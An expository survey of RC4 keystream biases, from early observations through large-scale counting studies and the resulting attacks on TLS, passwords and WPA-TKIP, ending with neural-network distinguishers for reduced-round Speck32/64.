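Nobody has proved anything about RC4 like the trail bound for AES. In 1997, Golić wrote in *Linear Statistical Weakness of Alleged RC4 Keystream Generator* that theoretical results about the statistics of such keystreams are difficult to establish, and that no results on RC4 had been published. By 2011, analysts had found many biases, some by counting and some by tracing the cipher's steps by hand. They could explain most of them because RC4 is short enough to trace this way.

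### How RC4 works

Rivest designed RC4 in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which kept the design secret. In 1994 someone posted it anonymously to the Cypherpunks mailing list, and its output matched that of licensed copies. RSA never officially confirmed the design, so early papers call it "alleged RC4".

The cipher keeps a table S with 256 entries, numbered 0 to 255, which contains each byte value exactly once. It also keeps two indices, i and j, that point to positions in the table. Together, the table and indices can be in about 2¹⁷⁰⁰ states. All additions wrap around at 256, so 255 + 1 = 0.

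The key-setup phase shuffles the table:

1. Put the values in order, so that S[0] = 0, S[1] = 1 and so on, and set j to 0.
2. For each i from 0 to 255, add S[i] and the next key byte to j, then swap S[i] with S[j]. If the key runs out, start again from its first byte.

The output phase sets i and j back to 0 and then repeats four operations for each keystream byte:

1. Add 1 to i.
2. Add S[i] to j.
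3. Swap S[i] with S[j].
4. Output the entry at position S[i] + S[j].

The index i visits every position in turn, while j jumps to positions that depend on the table. Each step changes at most two of the 256 entries, so the table changes slowly. Biases can arise because key setup does not shuffle the table perfectly. They can also arise in the output phase, where certain arrangements of a few entries force a particular output even after a perfect shuffle.

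A short-term bias affects a fixed early position in the keystream, such as the second byte, and comparing keystreams from many keys can reveal it. A long-term bias recurs throughout the keystream, so one long stream can reveal it. In theory, if a test on many streams has a noticeable advantage, some test on a single stream does too, and vice versa. Mantin and Shamir point out that in practice one advantage can be large and the other tiny, as with RC4's second byte.

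### Early observations, 1994 to 1996

The first structural result appeared in September 1994, when Hal Finney described a set of states that RC4 can never enter. In these states, j = i + 1 and S[j] = 1. The next step moves both indices forward by one and moves the value 1 along with them, so every later state is also in the set. Each step is reversible, so no state outside the set can lead into it, and RC4 starts outside it with i = j = 0. If the cipher could enter one of these states, it would repeat itself after only 65,280 steps.

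A year later, in a newsgroup post, Andrew Roos reported a class of weak keys. If the first two key bytes add up to 0, the first keystream byte equals the third key byte plus 3 with probability 2^(−2.85), or about 14 percent. By chance this would happen 0.4 percent of the time.

The first three steps of key setup cause this bias. The first two key bytes cancel, which usually leaves S[1] = 1 and j = 1. The third step adds 2 and the third key byte to j, and the swap then puts "third key byte plus 3" at position 2. The remaining steps leave positions 1 and 2 untouched with probability about e⁻², or 14 percent. In that case, the output phase starts with i = 1 and j = 1, swaps nothing, and outputs S[1 + 1] = S[2].

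According to Mantin and Shamir, this reduces the work of an exhaustive key search by about five bits. David Wagner posted further classes of weak keys on September 26, 1995. Roos observed that same year that the table reflects the key after setup, and in 2007 Paul and Maitra derived formulas for how strongly it does in *Permutation After RC4 Key Scheduling Reveals the Secret Key*. They called such bias "intrinsic" to a shuffle in which one index advances steadily and the other moves pseudorandomly.

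In 1996, Robert Jenkins published a link between RC4's keystream and its hidden table. If z is the output byte, the equation S[j] = i − z holds about twice as often as it would by chance. In one case out of 256, S[i] + S[j] equals i, so the output is S[i] and the equation must be true. In the other cases, it still holds about one time in 256. Many of RC4's biases arise this way, when a rare coincidence guarantees an outcome that would otherwise happen only by chance.

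### Biases throughout the keystream, 1997 to 2000

Golić derived the first long-term bias theoretically. He approximated the table by assuming that the lowest bit of S[x] equals the lowest bit of x, which is true slightly more or less than half of the time, depending on the table. His derivation uses such approximations six times, and because six is even, the errors from different tables do not cancel out on average. His result relates the lowest bits of two output bytes with one byte between them to the lowest bits of two successive values of i. The lowest bits of successive values of i always differ, so the two output bits differ slightly more than half of the time.

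Golić calculated that the two bits differ with a probability of about 0.5 + 4 × 10⁻⁷ and that detecting this takes around 2⁴⁰ bytes, or a trillion. He could check the prediction only on smaller versions of RC4. With tables of 16 and 64 entries, the simulated correlation was about 40 and 60 percent below the theoretical value, respectively, which he attributed partly to treating the approximations as independent. In *Statistical Analysis of the Alleged RC4 Keystream Generator*, Fluhrer and McGrew (2001) used a lower correlation and allowed 10 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives, and estimated that detection takes 2^(44.7) bytes, or 29 trillion.

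*Small bias in RC4 experimentally verified* reports a test of nearly 56 trillion output bytes that counted how often consecutive bytes were equal. There were 3.45 million more matches than the expected 219 billion, an excess of 7.4 standard deviations. The timed part of the computation took about 101 days, and the result did not identify the cause of the bias.

In 2000, Fluhrer and McGrew presented a more efficient way to combine theory and counting. If all tables and all values of j are equally likely, the exact probability of each pair of neighbouring bytes can be found by counting the internal states that produce it. This would have taken about 2⁶⁴ operations for full RC4, so they did the calculation for tables of 8, 16 and 32 entries. The same kinds of pair had unusual probabilities at each size, and they then looked for those pairs in the output of full RC4, using 2³⁸ bytes from each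 of ten keys.

They listed ten kinds of pair that are too common and two that are too rare, each for particular values of i. Most differ from their expected frequency by one part in 256, and the test that combines them needs 2^(30.6) bytes for an error rate of 10 percent. In the 32-entry version, where the exact distribution was available, a test using their selected pairs needed only about 10 percent more data than the best possible test on pairs.

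The pair 0, 1 shows how such an excess arises. Suppose that, just before an output, S[i] = 1, S[i + 1] = 0 and S[j] = i.

1. The cipher outputs the entry at position 1 + i, which is 0.
2. The index i moves forward to that 0. Adding 0 leaves j where it is.
3. The swap puts the value i (as it was before the step) next to the 1, and moves the 0 to position j.
4. The two swapped entries add up to the old value of i, so the cipher outputs the entry there, which is 1.

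This arrangement occurs about once in 2²⁴ steps, and the pair would appear by chance about once in 2¹⁶. The extra cases raise the pair's frequency by one part in 256. The mechanism does not depend on the size of the table, which supports generalizing from small versions of the cipher to the full one.

Fluhrer and McGrew also found arrangements that reveal part of the table. If the keystream begins with 2, 255, 2, for example, there is about a 1 in 253 chance, under their assumptions, that a specific arrangement of three entries and a specific value of j produced it. They could not turn this into a full attack because so much of the table remains unknown.

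### Why the second byte is zero twice as often as it should be

Mantin and Shamir published the best-known RC4 bias and its proof in 2001, and its cause can be explained in only two output steps. Their proof starts with a randomly shuffled table in which S[2] = 0, and they write X for S[1].

1. In the first step i becomes 1 and j becomes X. The swap moves the value X to position X.
2. In the second step i becomes 2. Since S[2] = 0, j stays at X.
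3. The swap exchanges S[2] and S[X], so that S[2] = X and S[X] = 0.
4. The cipher outputs the entry at position S[2] + S[X] = X + 0 = X, which is 0.

With X = 70, for instance, the first step puts 70 at position 70. The second step swaps that 70 with the 0 at position 2 and then outputs the entry at position 70, which is now 0. The argument fails only if X = 2, because the first step then moves the 0 away from position 2.

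Let N = 256. About one key in N puts the 0 at position 2, and Mantin and Shamir treat the second byte as uniform for all the others. The total is

Pr[second byte = 0] ≈ (1/N) × 1 + (1 − 1/N) × (1/N) = 2/N − 1/N² ≈ 2/N.

Assuming a random table introduces little error here. Sen Gupta, Maitra and colleagues note in *(Non-)Random Sequences from (Non-)Random Permutations* that the formula for the table after key setup also gives a probability of exactly 1/N for a 0 at position 2. An observer who sees a 0 as the second keystream byte can guess S[2] correctly half of the time, because half of those zeros come from the arrangement above.

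This bias is unusually large because the starting values of i and j are known. By Mantin and Shamir's general rule, a partial state that specifies i, j and a entries of the table and fixes b of the coming output bytes leads to a distinguisher that needs on the order of N^(2a−b+3) bytes. With one entry and one output byte, that is N⁴, or about four billion bytes. At the start of the keystream, i and j are known to be 0, so the distinguisher needs only about N keystreams.

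Similar conditions return later, because i comes back to 0 every 256 bytes, and j is also 0 about one time in 256 when it does. But Mantin and Shamir found no overall excess of zeros two steps later. When j is not 0, the output is 0 slightly less often than it should be, which exactly cancels the excess from the cases where j is 0.

Counting pairs of bytes can still detect the effect. Sen Gupta and colleagues considered bytes 256 and 258, 512 and 514, and so on. If j = 0 at the first position of a pair, each byte is 0 about twice as often as usual. Otherwise, each is 0 slightly less often than usual. These effects cancel for each byte alone, but the two bytes are both 0 with probability 1/N² + 1/N³ instead of 1/N². By the sample-size rule, detecting this takes about 2³² pairs. Since every 256 bytes contain only one such pair, the test needs about 2⁴⁰ bytes.

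### The first byte and the imperfect shuffle, 2002

In *(Not So) Random Shuffles of RC4*, Mironov treated the table as a deck of cards. In his simplified model, key setup goes through the deck once and swaps each card with one chosen at random from the whole deck. This cannot make all orders equally likely. Three cards, for example, have 3³ = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only 6 possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6. Choosing the card to swap with only from the current position onwards would make all orders equally likely.

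Mironov measured how uneven the result is. Each step swaps two different entries unless i = j, which happens about once in 256 steps. A guess about whether the table is an even or odd number of swaps from its original order can therefore be right with probability ½(1 + e⁻²), or about 57 percent. A more sensitive test, based on where each value ended up, had an advantage of 60 percent directly after key setup, 3.4 percent after another 256 steps and 0.1 percent after 512. Both tests need access to the hidden table, so they are not attacks in themselves.

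The uneven shuffle affects the first keystream byte. Mironov plotted the byte's distribution and found a wave-like curve with differences of about 0.6 percent. He estimated that about 1,700 first bytes are enough to recognise this bias with an error rate of 10 percent in each direction. That estimate looks too low. The number of samples needed is roughly 1 divided by the sum of p q² over all byte values, where p is a value's expected probability and q is its relative deviation. If none of the 256 values deviates by more than 0.6 percent, the sum is at most 0.000036, which implies at least 28,000 samples.

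Mironov's formula for the position of each single value was not enough to calculate the curve, because the first output byte depends on several entries. About ten years later, Sen Gupta and colleagues derived the full distribution by estimating the joint probabilities of three entries. They also calculated the distribution for a perfectly random table. The wave almost disappears in that case, so it comes from key setup. The values 0 and 1 are still slightly too rare, each with a probability of about 1/N − 1/N², because of the output phase alone.

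### Pairs that repeat, 2005

Mantin (2005), in *Predicting and Distinguishing Attacks on RC4 Keystream Generator*, found that a pair of output bytes tends to come back after a short gap. If A and B are two byte values, the keystream contains patterns such as ABAB, or AB, a few other bytes and AB again, more often than random data would. For a gap of G bytes between the pairs, a repeat has probability

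2⁻¹⁶ (1 + e^((−4−8G)/256)/256).

The relative bias is just under one part in 256 without a gap and shrinks by about 3 percent for each additional byte.

This bias arises when the two indices exchange places. Suppose that j is a short distance ahead of i and that the next entry i reaches is 1. Both indices then move forward by one place, and the cipher produces the bytes A and B. If j is back at the old position of i when i arrives at the old position of j, the cipher combines the same entries in reverse order. The order doesn't matter because the output step uses S[i] and S[j] only through their sum. The cipher therefore repeats A, and one step later B, unless another swap has changed the entries involved, which is more likely over longer gaps.

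Mantin derived the size of the bias using several simplifying assumptions and compared the result with simulations of 2¹⁶ keystreams, each 2²⁴ bytes long. Pooling the gaps gives a test that needs less than 2²⁹ bytes for a success rate of 90 percent, about a third of what Fluhrer and McGrew needed at a comparable error rate. For a success rate of two thirds, 2²⁶ bytes (67 million) are enough.

The same paper describes partial states that tend to recur and produce the same output again. They make it possible to predict one bit with 85 percent probability, which violates the next-bit criterion for a pseudorandom generator. But the prediction requires 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) output bytes.

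A variant called RC4A provides a check on this explanation. For each output byte, it uses one table to determine the position and reads the byte from the other. According to Mantin, most of RC4's special arrangements have no visible effect in RC4A, because they need the same entries to determine the position and supply the output. Repeated pairs depend only on the position being the same twice, and they occur in RC4A with about the same bias as in RC4.

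But the analysis was not correct for every pair. *Analysing and exploiting the Mantin biases in RC4* (Bricout, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) showed that Mantin's mechanism cannot work if A or B is 1, because the entry 1 would have to meet two conflicting requirements: being the entry that moves j and being the entry that the cipher outputs. If A = B, the bias is stronger than Mantin's formula implies, because fewer entries have to stay in place. Earlier experiments had averaged over all values of A and B, which hid these differences.

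### Zeros in bytes 3 to 255, 2011

Mantin and Shamir had also claimed that no later byte in the early keystream shares the second byte's bias toward zero. In 2011 Subhamoy Maitra, Goutam Paul and Sourav Sen Gupta proved that bytes 3 to 255 are all biased toward zero, although far more weakly than the second byte.

The bias begins in the first output step, which starts with j = 0 and adds S[1] to it, so the value v at position 1 moves to position v. This roughly doubles the chance that a position r contains its own number, from about 1/N to 2/N. If S[r] is still r when i reaches r, the swap moves r to position j and brings another value x to position r. The cipher then outputs the entry at position x + r. If x = 0, that is position r itself, which now contains 0. Otherwise the output is 0 only by chance, so the probability of a zero in this case is about 2/N.

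When S[r] is not r, zeros are slightly too rare. The two effects would cancel if S[r] = r had its normal probability of 1/N, but the first step has raised that probability. The excess of zeros shrinks towards byte 255 because j has more chances to change position r before i reaches it.

Sen Gupta and colleagues give the probability of a zero at byte r as about 1/N + c/N², where c is 0.35 at byte 3 and falls from 1.34 at byte 4 to 0.24 at byte 255. By the sample-size rule, detecting the bias takes about 9 million keystreams at byte 4 and 285 million at byte 255. These figures come from a corrected proof. The 2011 version started from the table before the first output step, so it left out the jump from 1/N to 2/N, and its results visibly differed from the experiments.

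### The biases compared

The table lists the main discoveries up to 2011. Sample sizes are in keystreams for short-term biases and in bytes for long-term biases. They correspond to different success rates and are only roughly comparable.

| Year | Found by | Bias | Size | Samples needed | Type | Theory or counting first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Roos; Wagner found related weak keys | First byte equals third key byte plus 3, if the first two key bytes add up to 0 | 14% instead of 0.4% | A few dozen, but only from the 1 key in 256 that is weak | Short-term | Observation first; formulas after 12 years |
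| 1997 | Golić | Lowest bits of bytes t and t + 2 differ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ above one half | 2⁴⁰, later revised to 2^(44.7) | Long-term | Theory first |
| 2000 | Fluhrer and McGrew | Twelve kinds of neighbouring pair | Mostly 1 part in 256 | 2^(30.6) | Long-term | Exact calculation for small tables, then counting |
| 2001 | Mantin and Shamir | Second byte is 0 | 2/256 instead of 1/256 | About 2⁸ | Short-term | Proof in the same paper |
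| 2002 | Mironov | First byte is uneven | About 0.6% | 1,700 by his estimate; probably at least 28,000 | Short-term | Theory explained the uneven table, counting gave the curve; full derivation after about 10 years |
| 2005 | Mantin | A pair repeats after a short gap | Up to 1 part in 256 | 2²⁶ | Long-term | Theory, with simulations in the same paper; corrected after 12 years |
| 2011 | Maitra, Paul and Sen Gupta | Bytes 3 to 255 are 0 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 2²³ to 2²⁸ | Short-term | Proof in the same paper; corrected by 2012 |

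Users can avoid the short-term biases by discarding the beginning of the keystream. A 1995 newsgroup post suggested dropping 256 bytes, and Mantin and Shamir also preferred that number. Mironov recommended at least 512 because his tests still detected an uneven table after 256, and his most cautious recommendation was 3,072. AlFardan and colleagues point out that TLS dropped none. Discarding bytes does not remove the long-term biases, which come from the output phase. Mironov warned that his model did not capture these biases.

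None of these biases reveals the whole table. The best attack Sen Gupta and colleagues cite for recovering the internal state takes 2²⁴¹ operations, down from 2⁷⁷⁹ in 1998. That is still slower than trying every key unless the key is longer than 30 bytes.

### How long the proofs took

How long it took to prove a bias after it was observed depended largely on how many table entries were involved. The second-byte bias involves one entry and two steps. Mironov's curve depends on the joint behaviour of several entries after an imperfect shuffle, and it took a decade to derive.

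A misleading experimental set-up can also delay an explanation. In 2010 Pouyan Sepehrdad, Serge Vaudenay and Martin Vuagnoux reported an unexplained connection between the sixteenth keystream byte and the table. When that byte was 240, which is −16 when numbers wrap around at 256, a certain table entry was 0 with probability 3.8 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Sen Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement for key lengths from 5 to 32 bytes, with a billion keys for each. The effect moved with the key length, so the number 16 came from the 16-byte keys in the original experiment. They then proved the bias and showed that the keystream reveals the key length.

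Larger counts soon produced more unexplained biases. In 2013, Sarkar, Sen Gupta and colleagues worked through a list of them in *Proving TLS-attack related open biases of RC4*. One was that the second output byte is 172 slightly too often, by about one part in 900. Part of the cause is a coincidence of arithmetic. Suppose S[1] = 172 and S[2] = 86. In the first step, j moves to 172 and the swap puts the value 172 at position 172. In the second step, j moves to 172 + 86 = 258, which wraps around to 2. Both indices now point to position 2, so the swap changes nothing, and the cipher outputs the entry at position 86 + 86 = 172, which is 172. No other value works this way in a table of 256 entries. Without the counts, an analyst would have had little reason to examine 172.

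Sarkar and colleagues also found that only certain key lengths make the first byte noticeably less likely than chance to be 129. They linked this to irregularities in the table after key setup. One of these, an anomaly in how often position 128 contains 127, had been an open problem for more than a decade before they proved it.

Most of these proofs assume at some point that the remaining cases behave randomly. This assumption made the calculations manageable, but it can be false. It led Mantin and Shamir to rule out biases that exist, and it gave Mantin a formula that is wrong for certain byte values. Experimenters found some of these errors by counting, but only when they separated the right cases. Mantin's formula, for example, had matched the average over all byte values for 12 years.

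## What did large-scale counting add, and how did biases become attacks on RC4?

Between 2010 and 2015, several teams counted whole families of patterns in RC4 instead of checking one suspected bias at a time. They found dozens of new biases and measured the known ones much more precisely. In the same years, researchers went from predicting that RC4's biases could expose secrets to decrypting a cookie sent by a real browser. Most of that progress came from better use of biases already published by 2005.

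### Searching whole families of patterns

In *Discovery and Exploitation of New Biases in RC4* (2010), Sepehrdad, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux searched for links between the keystream and RC4's internal state. At each of the first 256 output steps, they took four quantities: the index j, the two table entries that the step swaps, and the output byte. Adding, subtracting or omitting each of these gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Using a billion random keys, they counted how often each combination took each of its 256 possible values, then plotted the counts and looked for anomalies by eye. They limited the search to these combinations because the biases they already knew had this form.

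This method and a faster one based on Fourier transforms yielded 48 new correlations, but 23 of them appear to be by-products of one bias, a link between the sixteenth output byte and the table. Sen Gupta and colleagues later traced that link to the key length. A separate search that used only the key and the keystream yielded nine more correlations.

These correlations reduced the work of finding a 128-bit RC4 key only from 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹²². They were more useful against WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption protocol, in which each packet's key is a public value followed by the same secret. According to the 2010 paper, recovering a WEP key took 9,800 packets, and a 2011 follow-up lowered the figure to 4,000. Both figures were too low. In *Tornado Attack on RC4 with Applications to WEP & WPA*, Sepehrdad, Sušil and colleagues explained that the public values in the 2010 experiment had not been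 random, and that the 2011 figure came from a theory they had not tested. Their corrected attack needs 22,500 packets to succeed 50 percent of the time.

In 2013, Isobe, Ohigashi and colleagues listed the strongest known bias at each of the first 257 bytes and checked their new ones with 2⁴⁰ keys, or about a trillion. In one of the new biases, the first byte is zero about 1.5 times as often as it should be when the second byte is zero. They looked for similar links between each byte and the eight before it, and found none as strong as this one. Weaker links do exist in that range. For example, Vanhoef and Piessens later found that bytes 3 and 5 are both 4 about 0.4 percent too often. With 2⁴⁰ keystreams, a bias of that size would stand out by about 17 standard deviations, so a search for weaker links could have found it without more data.

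AlFardan and colleagues used 2⁴⁴ keys to measure the probability of every value at each of the first 256 keystream positions. They found that byte r takes the value r too often, and that at multiples of 16 it also takes the value 256 − r too often, which reflects the 16-byte key. These measurements exposed a problem with an attack that Maitra, Paul and Sen Gupta had proposed in 2011. The attack takes the most frequent ciphertext value as the message byte, which works only if zero is the most common keystream value. At nearly every position from 5 to 31, the value r is more common than zero, so the attack gives the wrong message byte.

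The same team also examined 2⁵⁰ bytes of long keystreams. They confirmed the biases in neighbouring byte pairs that Fluhrer and McGrew had predicted from small versions of RC4, and found no others of similar strength.

WPA-TKIP, the protocol that replaced WEP in 2003, required a much larger count. It gives every packet a fresh 16-byte key, but a public packet counter determines the first three bytes. The designers chose this structure to avoid known weak keys, but it introduced strong new biases that change with the counter. In 2014, Paterson, Poettering and Schuldt, in *Big Bias Hunting in Amazonia*, measured the keystream separately for each of the 65,536 relevant counter values. They rented 256 virtual machines with 8,192 virtual cores from Amazon and found biases up to byte 512, although earlier measurements had suggested that they fade soon after byte 256. An attacker who uses these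 separate measurements needs almost 16 times fewer packets than one who uses probabilities averaged over all counters, because averaging hides much of the structure.

The largest searches for pairs of bytes under ordinary random keys came in 2015. Vanhoef and Piessens found that each of the first 513 bytes is unevenly distributed and that the first two bytes are linked to all the others among the first 256. They also found a new long-term bias: bytes 256 and 258, 512 and 514, and so on take the values 128 and 0 together too often, by one part in 256. Garman, Paterson and van der Merwe (2015), in *Attacks Only Get Better*, measured neighbouring pairs over the first 512 positions for an attack on passwords.

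| Search | Keystreams | Computing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepehrdad and colleagues, 2010 | 10⁹ | Not stated | 57 correlations involving the key or internal state, many of them related |
| Isobe and colleagues, 2013 | 2⁴⁰ | Not stated | Strongest known bias at each of the first 257 bytes |
| AlFardan and colleagues, 2013 | 2⁴⁴ short and 2¹⁰ long | Not stated | Every value at the first 256 positions; no new long-term pairs |
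| Paterson and colleagues, 2014 | 2⁴⁸ for single bytes and 2⁴⁶ for pairs, all with WPA-TKIP keys | 63 virtual-core-years, about US$41,000 | Counter-dependent biases up to byte 512 |
| Garman and colleagues, 2015 | 2⁴⁴ | 4,800 core-days | Neighbouring pairs up to byte 512 |
| Vanhoef and Piessens, 2015 | 2⁴⁴ and 2⁴⁵ short, 2¹² long | 9, 16 and 8 processor-years | Many new short-term biases and several long-term ones |

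More data brings diminishing returns. The 2⁴⁴ keys used in 2013 were about 17,600 times as many as the billion used in 2010, but by the sample-size rule they reveal relative biases only about 130 times smaller.

### Testing millions of patterns at once

A larger search produces more false positives. The 2010 search covered 81 combinations, each with 256 values at 256 positions, or about 5.3 million counts. At a threshold of one in 10,000, about 530 of them would look biased by chance.

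Vanhoef and Piessens dealt with this using Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. Suppose a researcher tests five patterns, gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, and accepts a 5 percent chance of any false positive. Without a correction, the four values below 0.05 would all count as biases. Holm's method compares the smallest value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the third with 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The values 0.004 and 0.011 pass and 0.020 fails, so only two patterns count as biases.

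The correction requires surprisingly little extra data. For 5.3 million counts and an overall false-positive risk of one in 10,000, a pattern must deviate by about 6.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for a single test at the same risk. The deviation grows with the square root of the number of keystreams, so meeting the stricter threshold takes about three times as many.

Testing whether all pairs of values for two bytes are equally likely can also produce false positives. If byte 16 is 240 too often, most pairs that contain this value will be too common as well, even if byte 16 has no connection with the other byte. Vanhoef and Piessens therefore tested whether the two bytes were independent.

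Vanhoef and Piessens also needed a test that could detect a few unusual pairs among 65,536. The standard chi-squared test adds up the squared deviations of all the pairs, and this sum varies by about 360 by chance. Eight pairs that each deviate by six standard deviations would add only 8 × 36 = 288, which is less than the chance variation. They used the M-test instead, which is designed to detect a few outliers.

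A bias is also less likely to be a false positive if separate teams find it. AlFardan's and Isobe's teams independently found that byte r of the keystream takes the value r more often than chance would predict, and Isobe's team also explained this theoretically.

### Why standard tests did not flag RC4

RC4 keystreams generally pass standard randomness test suites such as NIST's SP 800-22. Cryptanalysts found the published biases through theory or with counts designed for RC4.

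One reason is the small amount of data. Testers often run SP 800-22 on sequences of a million bits, or 125,000 bytes. Any given pair of neighbouring byte values should occur about twice in such a sequence, and a bias of one part in 256 changes the expected count by less than 0.01. Even 1,000 sequences contain only 125 million bytes, less than a tenth of what Fluhrer and McGrew's specialised test needs.

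A longer keystream would not help a tester detect the short-term biases. In a billion bytes from a single key, the number of zeros varies by about 2,000 by chance, and the second-byte bias adds an average of only 1/256 of a zero. But if a tester collects the second byte from each of 10,000 keystreams, about 78 will be zero instead of the expected 39, a difference of six standard deviations. The simplest frequency test could therefore have revealed the bias if someone had run it on the second bytes of many keystreams.

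Vanhoef and Piessens saw this separation in their data. Their long-keystream dataset left out the first 1,023 bytes of keystream from each of its 4,096 keys, and their new short-term biases did not appear in it.

### How small biases add up to plaintext

Picking the most frequent ciphertext value exploits only one bias, whereas AlFardan and colleagues used all the biases at a position together. For each possible value of the message byte, they worked out which keystream bytes would have produced the recorded ciphertexts. They then chose the value whose keystream distribution most closely matched the one measured for RC4, since a wrong value assigns the frequencies to the wrong keystream bytes. Each ciphertext provides very little evidence, but with enough encryptions of the same byte, the evidence for the correct value exceeds the random noise.

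The large counts helped here because the method needs accurate probabilities to compare with. Paterson and colleagues simulated the same attack with probabilities estimated from 2²⁴ and from 2³² keystreams per counter value. The more accurate probabilities clearly raised the success rate for the same number of intercepted packets.

Attacks can also combine different biases. Web requests contain a lot of predictable text around a cookie, and Mantin's repeated pairs link that text to the cookie's unknown bytes. Vanhoef and Piessens combined 258 of these links with Fluhrer and McGrew's pairs. According to Mantin's formula, the 258 links provide about as much information as 32 of the strongest ones would, if the links are independent.

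An attacker who can check guesses only needs the correct answer to be near the top of a ranked list of candidates. Knowledge about the secret shortens that list. For instance, a cookie may contain only about 90 of the 256 possible byte values, and some passwords are far more common than others.

### Cookies, passwords and Wi-Fi packets

In the 2013 simulations, AlFardan and colleagues recovered a complete 16-byte cookie in 19 percent of trials with about 6.4 billion encryptions, in 72 percent with 8.6 billion, and in all 128 trials with 14 billion. Their browser could produce about 6 million encryptions an hour, so they estimated the full attack would take around 2,000 hours. They did not consider it a practical threat.

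Two years later, Vanhoef and Piessens needed only 1.2 billion encryptions, or about 75 hours of traffic, for a 94 percent success rate. Better statistics and trying up to 2²³ candidate cookies, which takes less than seven minutes, cut the time roughly twelvefold. The rest of the reduction came from a faster way of making the browser send requests. Vanhoef and Piessens had found many new biases in their own counts but used none of them in the attack because the older ones were sufficient.

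They carried out the full attack once, and it succeeded after 52 hours. The correct cookie was number 46,229 on their list of candidates, so trying only the most likely one would have failed. According to Virus Bulletin's *'NOMORE' attack makes RC4 a little weaker again* (2015), the connection between the victim and the website limits the attack's speed, so a faster computer would not help the attacker much.

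Recovering a password takes far fewer encryptions. With 2²⁶ encryptions, or 67 million, Garman and colleagues expected to find a six-character password within five guesses 44.5 percent of the time and within 100 guesses 64.4 percent. They took password frequencies from an earlier data breach and arranged for the password to appear in the first 256 bytes, where the biases are largest. Keeping it there requires a new connection for each encryption. They estimated that the attack would take 300 hours over a typical internet connection, or a few tens of hours on a local network. It uses about 200 times fewer encryptions than the 2013 cookie attack but is only about six times faster.

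The attack on WPA-TKIP is the fastest of these. In about an hour, Vanhoef and Piessens collected around 10 million encryptions of the same packet, and in nearly all of their tests they recovered its unknown bytes. These included an authentication code, from which they could calculate the key that protects packets against tampering, because WPA-TKIP's authentication algorithm is easy to reverse. RC4's biases exposed only a few bytes, but this separate weakness let an attacker use them to forge packets and decrypt others. Measuring the biases, which had to be done only once, took a further 10 processor-years. Vanhoef and Piessens cite a survey of 6,803 networks in which 71 percent of the protected ones still allowed WPA-TKIP.

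### The withdrawal of RC4

RC4 protected about half of TLS traffic in early 2013, partly because researchers had published several attacks on the way TLS used block ciphers, the main alternative. Many commentators recommended switching to RC4, but AlFardan and colleagues urged users to abandon it as soon as possible. Discarding the start of RC4's keystream would have required changes to every browser and server.

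On their website, AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that the attacks were not yet a significant danger to ordinary users but that they expected significant improvements, which came in 2015. By then Microsoft had already switched RC4 off by default for TLS in a preview version of Windows 8.1, and Google was working on a newer version of TLS with AES.

In February 2015, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, published RFC 7465. It forbids clients from offering RC4 and servers from accepting it. Garman and colleagues report that RC4 still accounted for around 30 percent of TLS connections in March 2015, and cite a survey in which 0.79 percent of about 400,000 popular sites supported only RC4. Chrome and Firefox dropped RC4 in January 2016, and Microsoft's browsers followed that August.

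RC4 lasted longer in Kerberos, the protocol that Windows networks use to check users' identities. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that by mid-2026 the servers that issue Kerberos tickets would allow only AES by default. Administrators can still enable RC4 for old equipment, so in 2026 it remains in some company networks, old Wi-Fi devices and old documents.

The main reason for the change in Kerberos was how Windows derives RC4 keys from passwords, not RC4's statistical biases. Windows uses a single fast hash and no salt (an extra value that makes equal passwords produce different keys), so an attacker who obtains a ticket can test likely passwords very quickly without contacting the server again. With AES, Kerberos adds a salt and repeats the hashing thousands of times, which makes each guess much slower.

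## What have neural networks found in weakened block ciphers?

Since 2019, cryptographers have trained neural networks to find structure in reduced-round block ciphers. They don't have to decide in advance what to count, as earlier researchers did with RC4. On a few small ciphers, these networks distinguish cipher output from random data slightly better than earlier statistical tests. No credible result covers a modern cipher with its full number of rounds.

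### Gohr's experiment on Speck32/64

Speck is a family of block ciphers that the US National Security Agency published in 2013 for small devices such as microcontrollers. Its smallest member, Speck32/64, encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. Each round treats the block as two 16-bit halves. It rotates the left half by seven places, adds the right half to it and XORs a 16-bit round key into the sum. It then rotates the right half by two places and XORs the new left half into it. The addition is the only step whose effect on a difference between two inputs is uncertain, because a carry may or may not spread to the neighbouring bits.

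The field began with an experiment on this cipher at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, describes how a network learned to tell apart two classes of ciphertext pairs, a problem from differential cryptanalysis. In the "real" class, the two plaintexts differ in one chosen bit, the same bit for every pair. In the "random" class, the two plaintexts are unrelated random blocks, and so are their ciphertexts, which makes this class equivalent to random data. The keys are random too, so the network has to find traces of the difference that do not depend on a particular key.

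The network receives the 64 bits of a pair as four rows of 16, one for each half of each ciphertext, so that bits in the same position line up. Its first layer combines the four bits at each position. Up to ten blocks of layers then combine neighbouring positions, and a final part produces a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as "real". The network has only about 100,000 adjustable weights.

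*SoK*, a 2024 survey of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, presents Gohr's testing as an example of good practice. Gohr trained the network on 10 million pairs, passing through them 200 times, and checked it on a million other pairs after each pass. Gohr then measured the best version's accuracy on several fresh sets of a million pairs, which had played no part in training or choosing the network.

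Gohr compared the network with a strong classical test. For this test, Gohr calculated the probability of every possible output difference given the chosen input difference, treating the rounds as independent. The test classifies a pair as real if its output difference is more likely under these probabilities than in random data. The last column shows the network's advantage, which is twice its accuracy, minus one.

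| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Accuracy of the difference table | Accuracy of the network | Advantage of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 0.858 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.576 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 0.232 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 0.028 |

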